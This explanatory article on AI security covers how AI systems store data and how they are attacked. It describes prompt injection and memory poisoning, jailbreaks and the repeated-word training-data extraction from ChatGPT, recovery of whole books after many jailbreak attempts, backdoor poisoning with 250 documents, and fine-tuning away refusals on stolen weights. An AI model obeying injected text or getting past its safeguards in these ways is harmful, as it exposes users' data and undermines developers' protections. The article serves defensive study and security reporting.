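# The security of AI systems: protecting the data they hold, and the public-safety risks when they are hijacked or disrupt other systems

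## What an AI system holds, and how it can be attacked

AI security is the part of computer security concerned with protecting the data in AI systems from unauthorized access and preventing outsiders from taking control of the systems. It overlaps with AI safety, which covers the harm these systems may do whether or not anyone attacks them. A chatbot that only writes text can leak a secret or give bad advice, but companies now connect the same kind of program to mailboxes, software, vehicles and industrial equipment, where its output may send a payment or open a valve.

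Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine each prediction. Developers set them by training the model on text from across the internet, then adjust them using sample answers and human ratings so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

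The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the context changes with each task. The context is all the text the model receives for a task, including its instructions, the user's request, and any documents and tool results that the application adds. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

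### One request, from user to mailbox and back

Suppose a user types "summarise today's email" into such an agent. The application around the model first assembles a context from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's sentence. One tool might search the mailbox, and another might send a message.

The model cannot access the mailbox directly. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it, and ordinary code carries out the operation. Here the request would amount to "search the mailbox, date: today". The application presents a credential (a password, key or token that proves a right of access) to the mail server, fetches the messages and adds them to the context. It then sends the model the original text, the model's request and the result.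 The application repeats these steps for each further request, such as one to open an attachment, until the model produces a summary.

Some products fetch the material before the model runs. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, takes the user's prompt, searches the organisation's data for relevant passages, adds them to the prompt and only then calls the model. Both designs put the day's mail into the context next to the user's words, although strangers wrote much of it. Both also leave ordinary code between the model's output and the outside world, where programmers can add a check.

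### Where the information sits

That small job involves at least six places that can hold sensitive information, and they differ a good deal in who can access them and how hard they are to clear.

The weights hold what the model learned in training, sometimes including passages it can reproduce. A customer's new emails enter the weights only if the vendor trains on customer data, and Microsoft states that it does not train its underlying models on Copilot's prompts, responses or retrieved data. This matters because data is hard to remove from the weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes two options. Exact removal of a person's data requires retraining the model, from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. Approximate removal edits the weights to reduce the data's influence, which takes less computation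 but gives weaker privacy protection.

The context holds the messages while the task runs, and anything in it can affect what the model writes next. If one email contains a door code and another contains a stranger's instructions, those instructions could lead the model to reveal the code.

An AI system often draws its context from a searchable document store. Copilot's store covers the user's mailbox along with Word, PowerPoint, PDF and other files. It represents passages as vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A search for a colleague's praise of a vendor can therefore find an email that says "amazed". This helps the user find a file without knowing its name, and it would help an intruder just as much. Microsoft limits retrieval to content the signed-in user may already open, regardless of who wrote it, so a stranger's email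 in the user's mailbox can be retrieved too.

Saved memory consists of notes that an agent writes outside its context and loads later, so that it can continue a long job after the context fills up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document can plant a memory entry in one session that changes the agent's behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. Neither session contains evidence of both the planting and the changed behaviour. One attack in the survey, MINJA, requires only ordinary queries to the agent and had an injection success rate of 98.2% in its developers' tests.

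Logs can also hold confidential data, though they are easy to forget. Microsoft stores the user's prompt and Copilot's response, with citations to the response's sources, as an interaction history. For Copilot Chat, a related product, Microsoft writes the prompt and response to an audit store before the user sees the response. When Copilot summarizes a confidential message, the log therefore keeps a second copy of the message's substance, separate from the original.

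Finally, credentials give access to other systems. An intruder who steals the agent's mail token can read the mailbox without involving the model. The damage depends on what the token permits. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access the task needs. An agent that summarises mail needs only permission to read it. If its token also permits sending, an attacker can use it for exfiltration (moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it).

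### What can go wrong, and who causes it

Security engineers usually judge a system by three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. The email agent violates it if it forwards the user's emails to a stranger. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended. It fails if hidden text in a supplier's message makes the summary show the wrong bank account for an invoice. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can undermine it by sending inputs that require unusual amounts of computation, which makes other users wait.

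NIST sorts attacks on AI by the same three properties, though it uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", and adds a fourth goal for generative systems: getting around the owner's restrictions on their use. In Chu's survey of 116 papers, integrity is the main target at every layer of an agent, because the harm usually appears as actions the user did not want, and availability is seldom the target. Chu classified the papers alone, and the survey covers published research, most of it on software. When a system controls a pump or routes ambulances, an attack may do all its harm by stopping the system.

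The properties describe the damage. Choosing a safeguard also requires knowing who caused it, and there are three routes.

Hijacking an AI system means making it act for an outsider instead of its user or owner. The common method against language models is prompt injection, which places instructions in text that the model reads. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in an email, web page or file, as in EchoLeak, where an email made an assistant leak its user's data. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system or knowledge of its code, only a way to get text in front of it. Systems that process images or sensor readings face a related method called the adversarial example. This is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it, such as a doctored road sign.

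In misuse, the system's own user uses it for a harmful purpose, such as having the email agent write fraudulent messages to colleagues. If the model refuses, the user may try a jailbreak, a request worded to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Checking the user's identity does little to prevent misuse, since the user is authorized to log in.

A disruptive system harms or interrupts other systems without an attacker directing it. If told to clear out old newsletters, the agent might delete a year of invoices, or send the mail server so many requests that it stops responding for the whole office. Filters for malicious text would not prevent this, because no malicious text is involved. A strict limit on what the agent can delete, and how fast, would contain the damage on all three routes.

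### Security and safety

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two fields by intent and illustrates the difference with an example. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives and checks that the result matches the checksum. Random noise will rarely change the message without causing a mismatch. But Eve can deliberately replace the message and compute a new checksum for it, because the formula is public. A better checksum would catch more accidental errors but wouldn't prevent this attack. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold.

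Security means resistance to an adversary. "Safety" has a less settled meaning. Lin and colleagues use it only for unintended harm, while the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they discuss, also includes malicious use. Where machines can hurt people, it is more practical to define safety broadly, as avoiding harm from any cause, because a pedestrian hit by a car suffers the same injury whether a hacker or a faulty sensor caused the crash.

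A system can have either safety or security without the other. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that behaves well in normal traffic but is open to remote hacking, and a medical system that is well protected against data theft but has biases that make it unsafe for patients. When software controls equipment, a security breach can become a safety failure, as when an attacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes. If the email agent's "send message" tool is replaced with one that sets the speed of a pump, the agent becomes part of operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. Text still enters the context, the model outputs a request, and ordinary code executes it. But a successful injection now moves physical equipment, and nobody can recall that movement as they might an email sent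 by mistake.

Safety flaws can also create security risks. A model that acts on whatever text it receives has a safety flaw even if nobody exploits it, and an attacker could use that flaw to control it. Fixing a security problem can in turn make a system less safe. For example, training a model to withstand adversarial inputs may lower its accuracy on normal ones, and an operator of machinery might reasonably reject that tradeoff.

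### Two differences from ordinary software

Programmers have dealt with hostile input for decades. The textbook case is SQL injection, named after the language that programs use to query databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, for example in the surname field. If the program pastes that text directly into its own query, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

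A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter wants the model to assess the CV, not obey it, but the model predicts each token from all the text before it and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by marking the CV as data or training the model to give the recruiter's instructions priority. Neither method guarantees that the model will treat the CV only as data, whereas a parameterised query does guarantee this for the input to a database.

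NIST identifies the same flaw and calls it similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees about the cause but considers the comparison dangerous, because it suggests that a complete fix will come and he thinks there may never be one. He recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer rights can trick into using its privileges for them, and assuming that anyone who gets text into the context could use any tool the model can call. Chu ranks the sources of an agent's instructions, from most to least trusted, as developer, operator, user and environment. The environment includes web pages and incoming mail, yet Chu finds that most implementations implicitly give it a high level of trust.

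The second difference is that a model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers acting together. When a conventional mail program forwards messages it shouldn't, a programmer can read the source code, find the faulty line and change it. A model has no equivalent line that makes it obey instructions found in email. Researchers can estimate which parts of an input influenced an output, but these estimates fall well short of a complete list of what the model might do.

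Repairing a model is imprecise. Developers train it further and test whether the unwanted behaviour has gone. NIST points out that common learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs available for some cryptography, so most defences are trusted only because they have worked in trials, and a new attack may defeat them. Chu cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. The owner of the application around the model, however, can correct a faulty permission check as in any other program.

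Every AI system still contains a great deal of ordinary software with ordinary weaknesses, and it is unclear how far established security practice covers the rest. SQL injection is a mixed precedent. David C recounts that the attack was known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build generative AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection. Meanwhile, some AI companies have lost data through kinds of failure that were already well known in 2010.

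## DeepSeek, McHire, Moltbook and Drift: data lost through ordinary security failures

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become famous, left a database of its logs open to anyone on the internet. Wiz, a cloud-security firm, found it within minutes of starting to check the company's public systems for weaknesses. Most of the 30 or so internet addresses Wiz checked were harmless, but two accepted connections without a password to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies often use to store logs.

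One table held over a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. A visitor could read the database and run commands on it. Depending on the database's settings, they might also have been able to fetch passwords and files from the server. Wiz says it didn't run any intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, and that DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz contacted the company. Fortune (2025) reported the exposure on 31 January, after Wiz had published its findings.

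The scale of the breach is hard to judge because Wiz doesn't say how many people were affected, how long the database was open, or whether anyone else got in. A million log entries could come from far fewer users, since one conversation can produce many entries. The date of the first entry doesn't show when the exposure began, because the database could have been in use for weeks before it was accidentally exposed.

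DeepSeek's database did not use authentication, the step of checking who is making a request before answering it. Database software has offered this for decades. A firewall rule that limited connections to DeepSeek's own machines would also have kept strangers out.

### Moltbook: a public key with no rules behind it

A year later Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, had also left its database open. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. A site built on Supabase commonly sends each visitor's browser a key that identifies the site's database, so anyone can find the key in the page's code. This is safe if the developer has turned on row-level security, which makes the database check each row against a rule such as "only this agent's owner may read its record". Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave any visitor administrator access,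 according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

The database contained 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of a thief using a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency scam. Some of the private conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys, so a wrong setting at Moltbook also exposed accounts at unrelated companies.

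Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables but still let them edit live posts, which Wiz demonstrated by doing so. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have added a prompt injection to a post to try to hijack other people's agents.

Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first made contact on 31 January 2026. Wiz doesn't say how long the data had been exposed before that, and it reports no malicious use. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so it probably wasn't hard to find. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the code. Wiz suggests that coding assistants should turn on row-level security by default. That seems sensible, since people who haven't written the code are less likely to notice a missing rule.

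### McHire: a guessed password and numbered records

One account on McHire, the recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, had 123456 as both its username and its password.

Applicants on McHire chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry applied for a job and tried a prompt injection on Olivia. According to their write-up, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, it failed because the bot seemed limited to preset replies. They then noticed a small link for Paradox staff on the managers' login page and guessed the password on their first attempt.

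The account controlled only a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox. Carroll and Curry applied for one of its test jobs and watched how the site fetched their application. Each record had a number, and theirs was about 64.2 million. When they requested a lower number, the server returned another applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, along with a token for logging in as that person.

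Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The server returns whichever record the browser requests, without checking that the account is allowed to see it. The fix is to check every request, in this case by confirming that the applicant had applied to the account's restaurant. Random record numbers would have been harder to guess, but anyone who obtained one could still have used it.

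Carroll and Curry say the flaw exposed more than 64 million applicants. Paradox disputes this in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), saying that most of the chat records weren't tied to a candidate and contained no personal information, but it doesn't say how many did. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details, and Paradox says only those five people had their information viewed. The 64 million figure is best read as the number of records that could be accessed. How many people's information they contained is unknown.

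Paradox also says that, according to its records, no other outsider used the test account, which nobody had logged into since 2019. This suggests that nobody else exploited the password, which had apparently been in place for about six years. It is weaker evidence that nobody exploited the IDOR, because Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have done so. The password stopped working within two hours of their reporting both problems, and Paradox confirmed the full repair the next day.

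The company's penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had missed the IDOR. Paradox had also passed audits for two well-known security standards in 2019, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). Paradox told the site that it hadn't held its contractors to its internal standards at the time of those audits. The site also uncovered a separate theft from June 2025, when malware on a Paradox developer's device stole hundreds of passwords. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients. Paradox says few of the stolen passwords were still valid, but the thieves also took login cookies, which prove to a website that someone has already signed in. A thief can sometimes use one to skip both the password and any second check.

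### Drift: from one chat agent into hundreds of companies

Companies' software uses similar proofs to connect to other software. Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many of these businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, using OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets an account's owner give one service access to another without sharing a password. The owner approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues Drift a token. Unless Salesforce adds further checks, anyone who presents the token gets whatever access the owner approved.

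Drift therefore held tokens for many companies. According to The Hacker News (2025), investigators from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant found that an intruder had been in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's September update still did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The published findings describe no attack on Drift's language model.

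From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform behind the thefts. The tokens made the requests appear to Salesforce to come from an application that the customer had approved.

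Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that had used Drift on its website, published an account of what the thief did with its token. On 12 August the thief logged in and listed the kinds of data in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare handled support cases and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August they returned from a different server and copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

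The support cases then offered a way into the accounts of Cloudflare's customers. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to include passwords or keys when they report a problem, but some had done so anyway, and its staff found 104 Cloudflare API tokens (keys that programs use to access an account) in the stolen text. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. Larsen and colleagues believe the thief's main aim was to collect credentials like these, and saw the thief search the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. The thief may already have been testing such finds. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thief tested a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but it didn't work. Cloudflare thinks the token may have come from another Drift customer.

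The theft could spread in two stages, first from Drift to its customers and then from each customer to the people who had written to its support desk. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. By early September, 22 had confirmed that they were affected.

Each customer's losses depended on which systems it had connected to Drift. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct link to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Elastic, a software company, found its Salesforce records untouched but one email account exposed through a separate connection called Drift Email. These differences show how least privilege, or giving a tool only the access it needs, reduces harm, even where the customer hadn't limited access deliberately. It's hard to see why a tool for talking to website visitors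 needed permission to export every support case.

Making access tokens expire quickly, the usual remedy for this kind of theft, wouldn't have been enough here because the thief also took refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Refresh tokens therefore need limits too. Cloudflare recommends replacing credentials regularly, accepting a partner's token only from known internet addresses, and watching for large exports. Salesloft later reported that it had shortened sessions for its internal systems, cut privileges to the minimum and improved its logging.

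Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, which ended that access but couldn't recover the data. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications but didn't mention the theft of tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected and told its own customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export. Until then, those customers had little reason to replace the keys they had pasted into support cases. Reporting duties, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, are meant to shorten such delays.

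### Why counts of AI incidents are unreliable

The available counts don't show how common such breaches are compared with attacks on models. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), an entry in a monitor that classifies news articles, labels DeepSeek's open database an "AI Incident" because the company's product was an AI app and the breach exposed its users' data. The label is defensible, but a total built this way counts a missing password together with a prompt injection such as EchoLeak, and the two call for quite different safeguards.

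Totals also depend on the unit counted. Drift could count as one incident, 22, or more than 700. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, and anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script.

Surveys by security vendors deserve still more caution, because respondents may use their own definitions of an AI incident and the vendor usually sells a remedy. Wiz argues that the immediate dangers to AI applications come from the infrastructure around them, which it also sells products to protect. Its two discoveries show that such failures happen at prominent services, but not how often, because Wiz was looking for this kind of mistake and breaches that nobody finds or discloses aren't counted.

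### What people type into chatbots

These security failures were familiar, but AI services hold unusually revealing data. An ordinary web form stores each answer in its own field, so engineers can give the sensitive ones extra protection. Paradox says that fields such as Social Security numbers remained protected throughout the McHire incident. Chat users may mention an illness or paste in a contract or a password, and the log keeps it all as text, with no separate field for secrets. Cloudflare had the same problem with its support cases and had to write special scanning tools to find the keys in them.

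A larger exposure in 2026 involved 302.ai, an aggregator that gives its customers access to many companies' models through one account. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes how the outlet's researchers found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in cloud storage that anyone could open. Images, video and audio took up most of the space, but the files also included over 144,000 chat logs, some containing birth dates and home addresses. Some of the logs came from a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users may never have heard of 302.ai. Because an aggregator can keep its own copy of chats, they can leak even if the companies behind the models protect their logs carefully.

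Cybernews discovered the storage in early August and found it closed about a month later, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. The figures come from Cybernews alone, as 302.ai's owner hadn't replied. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the files but couldn't rule it out.

In November 2026 attackers stole chat logs from Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that this was the second security incident Fireworks had disclosed. The note-taking service Notion had been sending Fireworks its users' AI chats, partly to sort them by type for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* puts the share affected at about 1% of Notion's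 users, while 24tv.ua's *Хакерская атака привела к утечке данных из Notion* ("Hacker attack led to a data leak from Notion") puts it at under 1% of workspaces.

Fireworks told its partners on 2 November that it thought the intruders had reached only synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that real customer records might be involved. Notion had already cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its files there on 3 November, but the chats had been stolen by then. Most of them carried no author's name or workspace identifier, which gives users some protection, but they still contained what people had typed. A password or key in a stolen chat keeps working until its owner cancels it with the service that issued it.

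## Information inside the model: memorised records, planted triggers and stolen weights

Notion could delete its files from Fireworks after the break-in, but text a model learned in training is much harder to remove. Outsiders cannot recover most of that text, but the model can reproduce some of it word for word.

### How a model memorises a phone number

In training, a program runs the model on a passage, compares its predictions with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Most adjustments improve the model's predictions for many passages, because thousands of pages follow the same grammar and repeat the same well-known facts. These adjustments also help the model predict new text.

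Suppose one page of the training data gives a plumber's seven-digit phone number. A model can't predict the digits from grammar. If it hasn't stored the number, it has a one in ten chance of guessing each digit and a one in ten million chance of guessing all seven. It can do better only by storing this number, and training reinforces that as it would any other improvement in prediction.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones. Each passage came from just one training document but may have been repeated within it, so this doesn't prove that a single appearance is enough for a model to memorise a passage.

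### Getting training text out of ChatGPT

A model that only continues text will often reveal what it has memorised when given a few random words from the web. Chatbots are harder to test because developers train them to hold a conversation and refuse some requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to extract memorised text from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

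OpenAI kept the training data secret, so the researchers needed another way to tell memorised text from invented text. They combined four public collections of web text, nine terabytes in all, and counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared verbatim in the combined text.

When prompted with random snippets, ChatGPT produced almost no memorised text, with only 0.02% of its output tokens belonging to a match. The researchers then asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it often began producing unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. With $200 of queries, they collected over 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9% contained details that matched the web collection.

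The researchers could not confirm the cause, but they suspect that a long run of one word affects the model in the same way as the marker that separates documents in training data, after which the model starts a new text. They found signs of this in LLaMA, whose internal calculations they could inspect.

The method undercounts memorised text. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web, while their own collection had matched only 70. The method also can't recognise text that was never public, so the study provides little evidence about the worst case, a model trained on a company's private records, where a leaked phone number might appear nowhere else.

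Developers commonly test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. When Nasr and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced under their attack, ChatGPT completed only 3.5%. A related OpenAI model without the chat training completed 75%. Chat training had hidden most of the memorised text from the common test.

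The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reported that ChatGPT later flagged requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms. That rule blocks one prompt but leaves the memorised text in the weights.

### Whole books from commercial models

The problem remained two years later, when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak that randomly reworded the request until the model complied.

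After 258 attempts to bypass its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. Gemini produced 76.8% and Grok 70.3%. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter, about 4% of the book. The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models' security.

Famous novels are easy targets because copies and quotations of them are all over the web, and Nasr and colleagues found that duplicated text is easier to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier research had already extracted from an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and they knew how each book began. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The results are good evidence that safeguards didn't reliably stop commercial models from reproducing memorised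 text in 2025, but much weaker evidence that someone could extract a private person's address, which might appear on only one or two pages.

The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Differential privacy and its price

Refusals and filters only act once the model has memorised something. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a model can memorise in the first place. The definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes *S*,

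Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Let *S* be the outcome that the model prints the plumber's phone number. *D* includes the page with the number, and *D′* leaves it out. The inequality limits how much more likely the page can make that outcome. The number ε (epsilon) sets the maximum ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Smaller values of both give stronger privacy.

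Google's VaultGemma was trained with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00000000011. A model that never processed the page has a one in ten million chance of guessing the plumber's number. Since e² is about 7.39, training on the page with these values can raise that chance to at most 7.39 × 0.0000001 + 0.00000000011, or about 7.4 in ten million, so the model is still very unlikely to output the number.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained a one-billion-parameter model of the same name with differential privacy from the start. For each passage, the training program calculates how it would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined change from about 518,000 passages. The model still learns a fact that many passages share, because their contributions add up, but the noise masks a phone number that only one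 of them contains.

The researchers tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data, giving it 50 tokens from each and comparing its output with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. The VaultGemma result is more convincing than a similar result for ChatGPT would be, because VaultGemma has had no chat training that could hide what it has memorised.

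The guarantee applies to a single passage of 1,024 tokens rather than to a person. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. If seven passages contain the plumber's number, the standard rule for groups of records multiplies ε by seven, to 14. Because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the maximum chance in the example rises from 7.4 in ten million to about 12%. The true chance may be far lower, but a 12% limit offers little assurance.

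Privacy protection also made the model worse. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size without that protection, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The first three rows come from Sinha and colleagues. The last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which uses FactScore, a measure of how many of the factual claims in a model's writing are correct.

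| Test (scores in %) | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 71.3 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 61.0 | 39.1 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 39.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, science topics | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma fell furthest behind on general knowledge, which makes sense because the noise added in training hides details that only a few pages mention, whether they are obscure facts or phone numbers. Not all of the gap is due to privacy, however. VaultGemma used the training data of the older Gemma 2 models, so Gemma 3 1B probably benefits from other improvements too. A hospital that wants to train on patient records might accept the weaker performance, but a company selling a general-purpose chatbot probably wouldn't.

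### Planting a trigger with 250 documents

Rare text can also change how a model behaves. In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to the training data to plant a behaviour, usually a backdoor that stays inactive until the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model seems normal. A backdoor is stored in the weights, so an agent's owner can't simply delete it as they could a malicious note in the agent's saved memory.

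Researchers used to think of poisoning as a percentage of the training data. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a model's training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the same percentage would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models train on more data, so they seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean data. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach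 the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

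Gibberish is easy to measure and does little harm. A backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools would be far more dangerous, but the study didn't test one. It tested whether a trigger could make a model answer harmful requests, but only by poisoning the data for fine-tuning, the later training on sample answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Tampering with this smaller, more carefully chosen dataset would be harder than publishing a web page, though developers often buy such data from outside contractors.

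Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive a developer's safety training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they planted a trigger that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened its effect. It is also uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

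The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. These checks are probably the developer's best chance to stop an attack, because the developer can examine the documents after the attacker can no longer change them. But filters that look for unusually large amounts of suspicious text won't catch 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

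### What a thief gets with the weights

A company that runs its own model can filter requests and answers, limit how many requests a customer sends, and close suspicious accounts. These safeguards run on the company's servers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. The copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can undo that with further training. Souly and colleagues used a similar method to change how Llama responded to harmful requests, fine-tuning it on examples of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues, whom they cite, found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it to.

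Theft also makes memorisation and backdoors more dangerous. Someone with the weights can try thousands of prompts for memorised text without the developer noticing, and anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can keep using it on the stolen copy. OpenAI could change ChatGPT after the repeated-word attack, but no developer can repair a stolen copy. The thief still needs suitable hardware, which is expensive for the largest models.

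*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, sets out how to protect weights. It identifies 38 methods of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

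| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hacking organisations, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations when the theft is a top priority for them |

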